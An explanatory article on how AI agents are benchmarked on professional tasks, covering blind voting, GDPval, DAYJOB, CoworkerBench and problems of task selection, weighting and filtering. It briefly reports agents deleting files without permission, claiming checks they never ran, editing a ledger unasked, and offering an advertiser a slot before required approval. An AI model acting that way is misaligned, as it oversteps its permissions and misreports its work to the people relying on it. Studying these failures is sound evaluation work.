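# Evaluating AI agents on professionals' daily work: tasks, feedback and scoring

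## From rating chatbot replies to judging finished work

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as files, a browser or a command line. People give an agent assignments rather than just asking it questions, as they would a chatbot. It opens the files, looks things up, runs the calculations and returns a report, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Definitions vary, but they tend to focus on autonomy, goals and the ability to finish long, complex tasks, according to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of 30 agents on the market. Evaluating agents on professional work means judging how well they carry out such assignments by the standards of people who do them for a living.

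A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and memory and runs it as an agent. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines an agent as the model and the harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together. A deliverable is the finished product of a task, such as a memo or a slide deck. A trace is the full record of a run, with its messages, tool calls, errors and files. A professional, here, is a person with paid experience in the occupation a task comes from. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, so that researchers can compare agents. Some benchmark makers use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, to decide which tasks belong to a job.

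### How people voted on chatbots

Before agents, the best-known way to rank models was a public vote. In spring 2023, researchers from a group called LMSYS opened a website for this, Chatbot Arena. In the post announcing it, *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) explained that they relied on people's votes because questions to an assistant can be open-ended, which makes it very hard to write a program that grades the answers. A visitor typed any prompt and got replies from two unnamed models, side by side. The visitor could keep chatting before voting for one model, a tie, or both being bad. The site showed the models' names only after the vote. The researchers turned wins and losses into a ranking much as chess federations rate players.

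The site started with nine models and collected about 4,700 votes in its first week. By January 2024, it had 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people, according to a later paper also called *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Arena, the company that grew out of the project, put the total above five million in February 2026.

This design worked well for short answers. In Chiang and colleagues' data, the average conversation lasted 1.3 turns, with a prompt of about 95 tokens (fragments of words) and replies of 269 tokens, or perhaps 200 English words. Voters had asked the questions themselves, so they knew what a useful answer would be, and everything they had to judge was on the screen. Because they only chose between two replies, thousands of strangers didn't have to agree on what a seven out of ten means. Votes were also easy to collect in large numbers, so one careless click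 mattered little.

To check how careful the voters were, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students rejudge 160 of these contests without the models' names, using a search engine to check the facts and spending three to five minutes on each. The visitors' votes matched the students' verdicts 73 to 83 percent of the time, while the students matched each other 79 percent of the time in one set of contests and 90 percent in the other. Most of the gap came from visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. That is a decent result for a free public vote, but it also shows that people miss errors in 200 words of text. In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that counts factual accuracy as well as preference.

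### Why a vote fails on a budget memo

In an invented example, a financial analyst writes a monthly memo comparing a department's spending with its budget. This month she gives the job to an agent: "Draft the October budget memo for the finance director. The ledger export and the emails are in the folder." The export has 3,000 lines totaling $630,000, against a budget of $600,000. In one of the four emails, the facilities manager mentions that the $48,000 rent invoice entered on 31 October is for November. Without that invoice, October spending is $582,000, so the department is $18,000 under budget rather than $30,000 over.

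Two agents do the job, and each delivers a two-page memo and a spreadsheet. One agent missed the email, but its memo looks better, with a clean chart and a firm recommendation to freeze hiring. A visitor who spent only a minute comparing the two would probably vote for that agent.

To vote well, the visitor would have to open the export, read the emails and redo the sum. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of office tasks from 44 occupations, professionals compared deliverables without being told who or what had made each one. Each comparison took over an hour on average. In an eight-hour day, a careful grader could therefore judge about a hundred chatbot contests but fewer than eight pairs of deliverables. The grader also has to know the occupation to judge the deliverables.

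Some faults don't show in the memo at all. If an agent types the total into the spreadsheet as a number instead of a formula, the total will be right at first but won't update when the analyst corrects a line. A reader who sees only the agent's closing message misses even more obvious faults. In GDPval, models from Google and xAI often promised a file and then failed to provide it, and more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made had stray black squares in them until the researchers told it to inspect its own pages. The grading instructions in *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, forbid graders from treating the agent's last chat message as evidence that a document exists.

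Unlike a chatbot that only replies, an agent with write access can also change the ledger. The agent that caught the rent invoice might have moved it to November in the ledger without being asked, and its memo would have been exactly the same. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent writes from the outcome, which is the state of things when the run ends. An agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. In October 2026, Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions and found agents that deleted files without permission or claimed checks they had never performed.

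The analyst's request also leaves out a lot, such as whether to compare against the original budget or the one revised in July, and whether the director wants causes or only figures. The analyst knows the answers, but the agent has to find out or guess, and a grader who isn't the analyst has to guess whether the agent guessed well. Anthropic advises writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, which in practice means spelling everything out. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42 percent of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. They tried this with only one model, but any complete request is easier to grade fairly and also easier to carry out than the one the analyst actually hands over.

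An agent may take forty steps to produce a memo, but the voter judges it with a single vote. An early mistake about an invoice date can carry through to the table, the chart and the hiring freeze, and a vote against the memo does not show where the problem began. Errors can carry even further in the projects in *DeliverBench* (2026), because in later stages the agent has to build on files it delivered earlier, including any flaws. One good run also does not guarantee another. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75 percent of the time. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 percent. Researchers call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of tries. Its chance of succeeding all three times, written pass^k, is 0.75³, or about 42 percent. The second measure matters more for a memo that is due every month.

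Voting can still be useful. *DSArena* (2026) uses it to judge complete data-science reports, but also collects the voters' reasons and measurements of each run. Arena, by contrast, dropped pairwise votes when it began to rank agents in June 2026.

### Better, acceptable, or worth delegating

Part of the difficulty is that votes are meant to show which agent is better, but people also use them to answer two separate questions: whether the agent's work is acceptable and whether delegating it saved time.

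Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, give a simple model of how preference and acceptance differ. A voter compares two answers of quality *a* and *b*, and finds an answer acceptable if its quality reaches a threshold *r*. The voter prefers the better answer, but presses "both are bad" if even that one falls below *r*. The threshold can therefore change without changing which answer the voter prefers. Chen and colleagues found such a change in 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models that had not changed in that time. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, among voters who chose a winner, the stronger model won as often at the end as at the start. The log contains no prompts, so the study could allow for harder questions only through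 tags and similar clues, but the rise also appeared on easy English prompts and within the same voters over time. An answer judged acceptable in 2023 therefore met a lower standard than one judged acceptable in 2024, even where the ranking still holds.

An agent can be better than its competitors and still fall far short of acceptable work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on real freelance projects and reported two scores. The first is the share of projects on which evaluators judged the agent's deliverable at least as good as the human's and acceptable to a reasonable client. The second ranks agents by comparing them in pairs to see which came closer to completing each project. In October 2025 the best agent reached only 2.5 percent on the first score, so a buyer who looked only at the ranking would have picked a clear winner that failed 39 out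 of 40 projects. Later agents have scored far higher.

Work that loses a comparison can also still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had additional professionals rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic".

Whether delegation saves time depends on things that no grader of the deliverable alone can see. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate it for a professional who tries the agent once, reviews the result, and does the job by hand if it isn't good enough:

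T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the agent's working time, R the time to review its work, H the time the professional needs to do the task alone, and w the share of cases in which the agent's work wins. On the paper's tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R 109. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, making it some 90 times faster than the professional, and won 39 percent of the time. T is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which makes the whole process only 1.12 times faster than the professional working alone. For the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5 percent of the time, the factor was 0.87, meaning people would have been quicker without it. On these figures, an agent has to win roughly 28 percent of the time before trying it saves time.

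The estimate underrates the agent by counting every deliverable that failed to win as worthless, though many were usable, and overrates it by ignoring the harm from catastrophic mistakes. The formula does show how much depends on review. The analyst can trust the $582,000 figure only after she has read the emails and added up the ledger, and by then she has done much of the work on the memo herself.

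### The stages of an evaluation

Xu and colleagues describe the general scheme in two steps. First, the agent takes a task T and a starting workspace E₀ and produces a trace τ, a changed workspace E and an outcome O. The score is then a judgment of all five, written S = V(T, E₀, τ, E, O). A visitor voting on chatbot replies needed only the task and the outcome.

How to fill in the rest is far from settled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. But most evaluations of professional work pass through the same stages:

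1. Choosing the tasks. Someone has to decide that a budget memo belongs in the test, and how much of an analyst's job it stands for.
2. Setting up the workplace. The agent needs the export, the emails, a spreadsheet program, and perhaps a colleague who answers questions.
3. Running the agent. The testers fix the model, the harness and the time limit, run the task more than once, and keep the traces.
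4. Collecting judgments. Professionals compare memos blind, or check each one against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that task ("puts October at $18,000 under budget"). An AI judge, a model that grades in place of a person, may do the same.
5. Scoring. The testers turn the judgments into a number, such as the win-or-tie rate, the share of blind comparisons in which the agent's deliverable is judged as good as or better than the human's.
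6. Comparing with real use. Do analysts whose agents score well send the memos out, and how much do they rewrite first?

Graders at the fourth stage often can't fix mistakes made at the first or second. If the person who set up the folder forgot the facilities manager's email, an agent that reports $30,000 over budget has done the job correctly, but a grader following the rubric will fail it. Anthropic describes a real example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A task can ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the automatic tests check only one location, so an agent that saves a working script elsewhere fails.

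## Choosing the tasks and the professionals who supply them

A financial analyst produces hundreds of pieces of work in a year, and a benchmark can include only a handful of them. The selection depends on where the benchmark's makers start looking. Some start from national statistics on occupations and pay. Others ask workers what they would like to hand over to AI, go to companies that already use agents, collect jobs that clients have paid freelancers to do, or predict where AI will earn the most money. These approaches produce different sets of tasks and professionals, so the same agent can score very differently on two benchmarks of "professional work".

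### Starting from occupations

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues chose the nine sectors that each accounted for more than 5 percent of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. In each sector they picked about five occupations, 44 in all, that pay the most in total wages and that people do mostly on a computer. They used GPT-4o to classify each occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or non-digital. An occupation qualified if at least 60 percent of its tasks were digital, weighted by O*NET's ratings of relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

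Total wages are the number of workers times their average pay, so this method favors large occupations and well-paid ones. Even if an occupation's workers are spread across the economy, the method assigns it only to the sector that employs the most of them.

The researchers then recruited professionals from each occupation. Applicants needed at least four years of experience and a record of promotion and management, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Fewer than one in ten applicants contributed tasks. These contributors had 14 years of experience on average, and each occupation had at least five. Each professional turned a piece of their own work into a request, usually with files attached, and supplied the deliverable. For example, an analyst might submit the request for the October budget memo, with the ledger export and emails attached, and the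 memo she wrote herself.

OpenAI's models first screened each submission and flagged problems, such as tasks that didn't fit the occupation or looked as if they would take only five minutes. The professionals could override these flags. A generalist then checked the task against the project's rules. Someone from the same occupation judged whether it was typical, and whether a colleague could complete it with the context provided. A third reviewer sent it back for changes until it was good enough. Each task got at least three human reviews, and the average was five. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published five for each occupation, 220 in total, as what it calls the gold subset.

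This reviewing makes it likely that each task is realistic, and reviewers gave the full set an average of 4.4 out of 5 for representativeness. But they rated tasks one at a time, and thirty typical tasks may not together represent the whole job. The gold subset covers 26 of the 41 broad work activities that O*NET lists for these occupations, but only 208 of their 1,470 specific tasks, or 14 percent. Patwardhan and colleagues left out physical work and anything that needs extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. The rule that a colleague must be able to finish the task from the files also excludes work that depends on knowing a particular office, as when the analyst knows which manager's emails to check. Such work is a large part of many jobs, including hers.

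### Starting from what workers want to hand over

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked workers whether they would like an agent to take over their work, which wages don't show. They took computer-based O*NET tasks that people do at least monthly and had workers in each occupation rate how much they would want an AI system to do each task for them completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Workers rated only tasks they said they knew, after considering whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their jobs. The resulting database, WORKBank, holds answers from 1,500 workers on 844 tasks in 104 occupations, collected between January and May 2025. The average rating was above 3 for 46 percent of the tasks.

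The survey found wishes for automation that records of actual use would miss. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 percent of conversations with the chatbot Claude in a sample from the preceding winter. That share isn't adjusted for how many people work in those occupations, so it is only a rough sign of unmet demand. Individual tasks also received few ratings. Shao and colleagues collected 7,016 in total, which comes to about eight per task at most. People who sign up for paid surveys or answer a message on LinkedIn may also feel differently about AI from colleagues who don't.

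Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) used these answers to build a benchmark, *JobBench*. They kept occupations whose average desire for automation was above 3, then ranked those by total wages and ended up with 35. Within each occupation, they kept the duties that workers wanted to hand over, provided an agent could do them digitally and someone could grade the result. They found professionals on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, and on the freelance marketplace Upwork, where they required a job success rate above 90 percent. The professionals sketched tasks, and AI tools helped expand the sketches into instructions, files and rubrics.

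JobBench has 130 tasks, half of them in an easier set. In the harder set, about half of the reference files are real public records and the rest are synthetic. JobBench's professionals wrote new assignments around duties that others had said they wanted to be rid of, whereas GDPval's submitted work based on what they had done in their jobs.

Li and colleagues show the difference this makes by comparing one task for reporters from GDPval with one from JobBench. Reporters most wanted to hand over the checking of facts against reference material. In the GDPval task, the agent edits an article using a packet of sources that someone has already assembled. In the JobBench task, it has to compare several years of water-quality data with federal guidance, find where pollution exceeded the limits and identify the communities at risk. The JobBench task is closer to what reporters asked for, but GDPval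 has 30 tasks for every occupation, and Li and colleagues chose only one for this comparison.

Choosing tasks by what workers want automated also introduces a bias, toward tasks that feel pointless. Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, asked 202 US workers about 171 tasks, using nearly the same question about automation as WORKBank. They also measured how pointless each task felt, using five statements, such as that nothing important would change if the worker stopped doing it. The desire to hand over a task was 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale when the task scored one standard deviation higher on pointlessness. Processing loan applications was among the tasks that felt most pointless, and planning fundraising events was among the least.

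A benchmark built from tasks that professionals want to hand to agents will favor routine work and paperwork over the decisions people like making themselves. That is sensible if the aim is to relieve workers of drudgery, but such a benchmark is a poor way to estimate how much of a whole job an agent could do, because it leaves out the parts people want to keep.

### Starting from companies and paying clients

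Professionals may want to delegate tasks that no customer would pay an agent to do. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected the 94 tasks in *AlphaEval* from seven companies. They looked for companies that relied on agents for revenue, had experts who could help define good work, and would share anonymized data, though not every partner met every criterion.

The researchers spent about a month with each company, because its first description of what it needed was seldom complete. One partner that handles clinical-trial data said it wanted Word documents converted to JSON, a format for structured data. In meetings, the researchers learned that the agent would have to work out the phases of the trial, extract the rules that trigger each step, match them to fields in a form and check that the results were consistent. The researchers and the company then agreed on which part of a long process could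 stand alone as a task, and where the right answer would come from. In one hiring task, the agent picks 6 of 24 résumés and is scored on how well its picks match the candidates the company chose to interview.

In AlphaEval, Lu and colleagues deliberately kept the companies' vague wording and unstated requirements, whereas professionals rated 89 percent of GDPval's tasks as well specified. AlphaEval is therefore closer to the way a manager hands over work, but its sample is narrow. Of its 22 finance tasks, 14 are market research based on start-ups' business plans, five involve turning meeting transcripts into advice on pitching to investors, and three involve extracting figures from annual reports. They cover little of the work of an analyst who writes monthly budget memos. Companies that tried agents and gave up are also unlikely to be among the partners, so the tasks probably overrepresent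 work for which agents already looked promising.

Freelance marketplaces offer a larger supply of work with a known price. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), who work at Upwork, built *UpBench* from 322 jobs that clients had posted on the site and paid for. They kept only fixed-price jobs with a single payment stage, and left out hourly work because its scope is harder to define. Top-rated freelancers then judged whether each posting contained everything needed to do the job. A posting failed if, for instance, it required access to a client's online shop or substantial follow-up questions. A second expert checked the jobs that passed.

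Clients paid for each job, so somebody wanted it done. But for privacy reasons, the experts didn't see the messages between client and freelancer or the work that the client accepted. They wrote the grading criteria from the posting and its attachments, so the criteria omit anything the client later clarified or changed. Yi and colleagues describe the jobs as simple and well defined, and say they chose them for feasibility rather than to mirror the marketplace. Even a sample that mirrored Upwork would include few tasks like a memo that depends on knowing the facilities manager, because clients post work that they can describe to a stranger in a few paragraphs. The Remote Labor Index has the same limit, since its projects also come largely from freelance platforms.

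### Starting from where AI could earn the most

All of these samples contain a lot of ordinary work, which Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) consider a mistake. They launched their benchmark, *GDPx*, in the newsletter SemiAnalysis in November. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields in which the most capable models pay for themselves many times over. They argue that benchmarks should track those models' progress by testing them in those fields, rather than by sampling according to share of GDP or O*NET's list of occupations. They chose eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law, finance, quantitative trading and AI research itself, and intentionally left out government, real estate and insurance.

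A follow-up by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, reports a total of 206 tasks from 14 specialized data companies. It also argues that many tasks already don't justify the price of a model as expensive as Claude Fable 5.2, so improvements in the best models matter only for work that is valuable enough. The tasks are very hard. The best model scored 12 percent at launch, and by late November GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3 percent. These low scores leave plenty of room to distinguish future models, whereas an easier benchmark might soon have several models near the top.

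The case for sampling by occupation starts from a different worry, that developers already concentrate on too little of the economy. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) mapped 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to 1,016 US occupations, with a language model labeling the tasks and people checking the labels. Lu and colleagues summarize the result as showing that agent development centers on programming and doesn't match where human labor and economic value are concentrated. If benchmark makers choose fields because AI already sells well there, developers will improve their agents in those fields, AI will sell even better there, and nobody will find out how well agents do elsewhere. For example, a county government deciding whether to buy agents can't learn from GDPx how well they would do its work.

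The two sides agree on more than the tone of the GDPx announcement suggests. Kan and colleagues make a good case for people who want to track the most capable models, if their revenue forecast holds. Sampling by occupation may still suit someone who wants to know how agents do at office work in general. Patwardhan and colleagues wanted to measure abilities before AI spreads through the economy, so they had to include fields it hasn't reached yet. GDPx also provides little information about some of the fields it does cover. At launch, nearly every model scored zero on its finance and legal tasks, so those tasks couldn't show which agent was better, or how any of them would do on easier financial work such as the budget memo.

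### Which kind of work a task stands for

Labels like "finance" or "reporter" are too broad to show which parts of a job a benchmark has sampled, and single O*NET tasks are too narrow to compare across occupations. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose a level in between. They grouped thousands of O*NET task statements with a clustering algorithm, reviewed the groups by hand and arrived at 18 work activities that recur across occupations. Analysis is the largest activity, with 1,732 of the 12,464 statements they classified, followed by administration with 1,517. Others include record-keeping, inspection, design, advising and coordination. These counts don't show how much time people spend on each activity.

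In this scheme, writing the budget memo is mainly analysis, and keeping the ledger is record-keeping. Hua and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers report four things: the activity, the conditions under which the agent works, what it must leave for the next person, and which part of that is scored.

Hua and colleagues tried this out on one task from each of three benchmarks. In the GDPval task, the agent plays a federal grant manager and builds a tool for assessing the risk of applicants. They classify this as design rather than inspection, because inspection begins only when someone uses the tool to review an application. A task from OfficeQA Pro, which asks questions about old US Treasury bulletins, combines record-keeping with analysis. One from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, combines record-keeping with carrying out a set procedure. Three tasks can't show the mix of activities in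 the full benchmarks, and Hua and colleagues say that GDPval would need much wider sampling for that.

The APEX-SWE task shows why the last item in their report matters. The agent must write a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. The tests check that the script runs and that a properly formatted, non-empty file arrives in the right place, but they never compare the file with the original list. Hua and colleagues wrote a script that uploaded only the first user, and it passed all six tests. They then read the test code for all 25 public tasks of this type, which nominally sample record-keeping, and concluded that an agent could pass 13 of them while delivering wrong data.

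### How much each task should count

Even a good selection of tasks leaves open how much each one should count. Suppose that the analyst spends 50 percent of her working time reconciling records, 40 percent writing analyses and 10 percent advising managers. An agent succeeds at 80 percent of the first kind of task, 50 percent of the second and 20 percent of the third. If each activity has a weight *w* and a success rate *s*, the overall score is the sum of *w* × *s*. Weighted by working time, it is

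0.5 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 62 percent.

If the three activities count equally, the score is (80 + 50 + 20) / 3, or 50 percent. The choice of weights can also change which agent scores higher. A second agent that succeeds at 60 percent of the tasks in each activity scores 60 percent under either weighting, which is lower than the first agent's score when activities are weighted by time but higher when they count equally.

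Weighting tasks by the time they take makes sense for estimating how much of the week's work an agent could take over. It is less suitable if the rare tasks are the ones where a mistake would have serious consequences. Time shares are also hard to get, since O*NET rates how often people do a task and how important it is, but not how many hours it takes.

Benchmark makers often sample by some unit, such as occupation, and give each unit equal weight. GDPval has the same number of tasks for every occupation, however many people work in it. Each task in its gold subset also counts the same, though the tasks take a professional from half an hour to 100 hours. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models won most often on tasks of up to two hours and less often as tasks got longer, so weighting by hours would have lowered the models' scores. AlphaEval's overall score is an unweighted average of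 its scores in six fields. Human resources has 11 tasks and procurement has 23, so a human resources task counts about twice as much as a procurement task.

UpBench counts every job equally, so categories with more jobs have more influence on the overall score. It has 91 jobs in engineering and architecture but only 12 in translation. Yi and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4, working on its own, completed 56 percent of the engineering and architecture jobs and 17 percent of the translation jobs. If the two categories had swapped sizes and the model's completion rate in each had stayed the same, its overall score would have been nearly ten points lower.

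Difficulty needs weighting too, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out. Two models may score nearly the same on a benchmark of mostly easy questions even though one is clearly better on the harder questions the user cares about. The paper proposes measuring how far the difficulty of a benchmark's questions is from that of the work it should represent. Doing this for an office requires knowing how hard its work is, and few benchmark makers have tried to find out.

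### Keeping only the tasks that models fail

Benchmark makers often adjust the difficulty in a cruder way, by running current models on a pool of candidate tasks and throwing out those the models solve. Applied to the first agent in the analyst example, this changes the mix of work considerably:

| Activity | Share of working time | Agent's success rate | Tasks in a sample of 100 | Tasks the agent fails | Share of failed tasks |
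|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciling records | 50% | 80% | 50 | 10 | 26% |
| Writing analyses | 40% | 50% | 40 | 20 | 53% |
| Advising managers | 10% | 20% | 10 | 8 | 21% |

The original sample matched how the analyst spends her time. In the 38 tasks that remain after filtering, the activity that fills half her week accounts for only about a quarter of the tasks, and the one that fills a tenth of her week accounts for a fifth. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that such filtering can remove all coverage of some skills a task requires, because the model used as the filter has already mastered them. A later model could then lose one of those skills without the benchmark showing it.

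Filtering can also distort the ranking. Suppose models A and B each fail 30 of 100 tasks, including 10 that both fail. On the full set they tie at 70 percent. If the benchmark's makers keep only the 30 tasks that A failed, A scores zero and B solves 20 of them, or 67 percent. Filtering with B would reverse the result. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested this on language-understanding datasets. On two of them, stronger models still tended to score higher, but the exact order depended on which model was used for filtering. A model's rank never improved when the filter was built on the same underlying model.

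The same problem arises when researchers filter tasks with a whole panel of models and then rank those models on the tasks that are left. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) calls this a form of circular analysis. Chance adds to the problem because an agent's results vary from run to run. An agent with a 50 percent chance of solving each task will fail about half of them on its first run. If the benchmark's makers keep only those failures and run the same agent again, it will solve about half of them, so its score on those tasks will rise from zero to about 50 percent even though the agent hasn't improved.

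Hard tasks are still useful, because a test that every agent passes can't show which is better. But a task can also be hard because it is broken. Suppose a pool holds 100 sound tasks and five that nobody can do because a file is missing. If a model solves 90 of the sound tasks, it fails 15 overall, and a third of those are broken. The better the model, the larger the broken tasks' share of its failures. Kan and colleagues say it takes real expertise to write finance or cybersecurity tasks that current models solve less than 20 percent of the time and that are hard for the right reasons. They say many popular benchmarks use unfair tasks instead.

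To remove tasks with missing files or impossible criteria, Li and colleagues ran several agents on each JobBench task a number of times and kept the task only if the runs, taken together, had met more than 90 percent of its rubric. This filter also removes sound tasks that are too hard for every agent they tried.

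## The files, tools and colleagues an agent is tested with

The analyst writes her October memo once, in an office that keeps changing. To turn that job into a test, benchmark makers have to capture the office as it was at one moment, so that every agent starts from the same place, and decide how much of it to include. The simplest tests give the agent a written request with a few files attached. Newer benchmarks include the clutter of a real folder, and some add colleagues who reply to messages.

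### From complete instructions to a cluttered folder

GDPval uses the simplest setup. Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026) report in *DAYJOB* that GDPval's published requests average 337 words and 1.2 files, and that 43 percent have no files. A budget-memo request of that length might say that some invoices belong to other months and which budget to compare against, in which case someone else has already worked out much of what the job involves.

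GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened these requests. They removed the directions to specific data in the files, the advice on how to approach the problem and the detailed formatting instructions all at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They also used an earlier version of the task set, so the scores can't be compared with GDPval's main results.

DAYJOB, a benchmark by Finley and colleagues at the data company Surge AI, pairs short requests with folders of many files. Professionals made its 50 healthcare tasks and 80 finance tasks, which take an estimated average of 13.6 and 16.6 hours of work, respectively. The healthcare requests average 49 words and come with about 20 files, while the finance requests average 81 words and come with about 26. Some files are irrelevant, such as the fire-drill records in a nursing patient's chart, and others are out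 of date. In one finance task, a bank memo gives a borrowing rate of 3.25 percent, but a screenshot of a later chat message from the chief financial officer gives 5.25 percent.

The workspaces in Li and colleagues' JobBench include files that sometimes conflict with each other. *Introducing APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and Nitski, 2026) describes workplace context as spread across documents and chat threads.

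Each DAYJOB attempt runs in a container, a sealed software environment that holds the same files and programs at the start of every attempt. The agent can't search the web or ask anyone a question. Its instructions are to infer its role and the deliverables from the files and to produce the best work the files support. Every task went through three layers of review, partly to make sure the files are enough to solve it.

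### Problems that the request doesn't mention

In one of the finance tasks, a colleague is about to send a new client the first reports on its fund and asks whether there is any reason not to send them. Someone typed in the share prices by hand from Bloomberg screens. One screen shows a price in South African cents, but the person entered it in rand, each worth 100 cents. A holding worth about $260,000 therefore appears in the reports as $26 million.

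GPT-5.6 Sol found two other pricing mistakes, which together understated the fund's value by $132,000, and recommended holding the reports. But it added that it had found no other reason to hold them. If the colleague had fixed the two mistakes and sent the reports, the client would have received figures $25.7 million too high.

In a healthcare task, a clinician asks for a review of the lab results before discharging a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a facial paralysis that usually passes. The chart also records neck pain after moving furniture and slightly slurred speech, which could mean a torn artery. GPT-5.6 Sol noted in its reasoning that facial weakness with neck pain could have a vascular cause, but then concluded that it shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary, and it found the discharge reasonable. The model had the relevant fact and deferred to the clinician anyway,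 so a better search of the folder wouldn't have helped.

An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the task's rubric, which typically has about 50. In September 2026, the best of 30 model configurations, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 24.7 percent of healthcare attempts and 23.9 percent of finance attempts. The median configuration passed 0.6 percent in healthcare and 2.5 percent in finance. The strict rule accounts for many of these failures. If meeting 90 percent of the criteria were enough, Opus 5.5 would pass 62.4 percent of healthcare attempts and 58.3 percent of finance attempts.

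But every criterion counts the same, so a looser rule would also pass agents that make serious mistakes. In the fund task, an agent could find the $25.7 million error and still tell the colleague to send the reports as soon as someone confirmed that the price was in cents, without waiting for the correction. It might then fail only one of 20 criteria.

DAYJOB has shorter requests than GDPval, fuller folders, longer tasks and a stricter passing rule. Finley and colleagues didn't vary these factors one at a time, so the low scores can't be attributed to clutter alone. They also report no scores for professionals on the same tasks, so we don't know how often a careful colleague would have noticed the cents.

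### Adding colleagues

An agent tested with only a folder of files, however cluttered, has no colleagues who reply to it or press it for an answer. TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark, was an early attempt to include them. It imitated a small software company, with internal websites and simulated colleagues the agent could message. In its makers' tests, the best agent finished 30 percent of the tasks on its own, though the models tested are now long out of date.

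According to *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026), colleagues in most such benchmarks mainly supply information that the agent needs for a technical task. The paper's own benchmark, released in November by the company Mercor, gives colleagues interests that can conflict with the agent's work. The paper distinguishes technical difficulty, which remains once the agent has the goal, the inputs and the authority to act, from organizational difficulty, which comes from the people around the task. In the budget memo, moving the rent to November is a technical problem, while working out whether the agent may tell department heads about a hiring freeze before the finance director has approved it is an organizational one. CoworkerBench deliberately keeps the technical difficulty low.

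The benchmark has 100 tasks in 60 occupations. In each task, the agent spends a simulated workday in a job at a small organization. It starts with a position, a name, an address and a folder of the material a new employee would get, such as the company handbook, but no assignment. Work is already in its inbox or arrives during the day through copies of workplace mail, chat and calendar apps.

In one task the agent is the programming director of a TV station, and a network broadcast has displaced a local show. The agent has to update the listings, inform the control room and the newsroom, and deal with an advertiser whose show has lost its slot. Under the advertiser's contract, which is in the agent's files, the sales manager must agree in writing before anyone offers a replacement. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent in the study, did this task three times. Twice it offered the advertiser a slot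 before it had the approval, and in one of those cases it later tried to withdraw the offer.

### Giving every agent the same workday

Language models play the 482 coworkers, each with a role, some authority and goals of its own. If the models also controlled when coworkers sent messages, one agent might face an awkward question that another never got, and the agents' scores wouldn't be comparable. Barres and colleagues therefore use an ordinary program to control when the coworkers act, and the models generate what they say.

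A coworker gets a turn only if something the agent sent or changed reaches it, or if the task's script gives it one. The script responds to the simulated time or the agent's actions, but never to another coworker's actions, so two agents that take the same actions at the same simulated times get the same scripted events. The simulated clock moves 30 seconds for each of the agent's turns, however long the model takes to respond, so a slow server can't cause a missed deadline. The script has a coworker speak first 422 times, but only 32 percent of those messages have fixed wording, and the coworkers word the rest themselves. If a scripted event doesn't happen as written, such as when a coworker paraphrases a fixed line, the testers discard the run.

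An AI judge grades the workday on 566 checks across the 100 tasks, each describing one thing the agent must do or must not do. A run passes only if it passes every check for its task. Barres and colleagues count a failed check against the agent only under these conditions:

- The agent could have known what to do. Every check cites the place where it could have found out, like the advertiser's contract.
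- The agent could have done it with the people and files available.
- The check fails the behavior it names and passes acceptable alternatives.
- The situation actually arose in that run.
- The record of the run contains enough evidence to decide.

The researchers tested the checks before using them. For each task, a correctly done reference workday had to pass every check. They also prepared 690 workdays with deliberate mistakes, and each had to fail the checks written for it. About 7 percent of the checks fail none of these flawed workdays, so the test doesn't show that those checks would catch a mistake.

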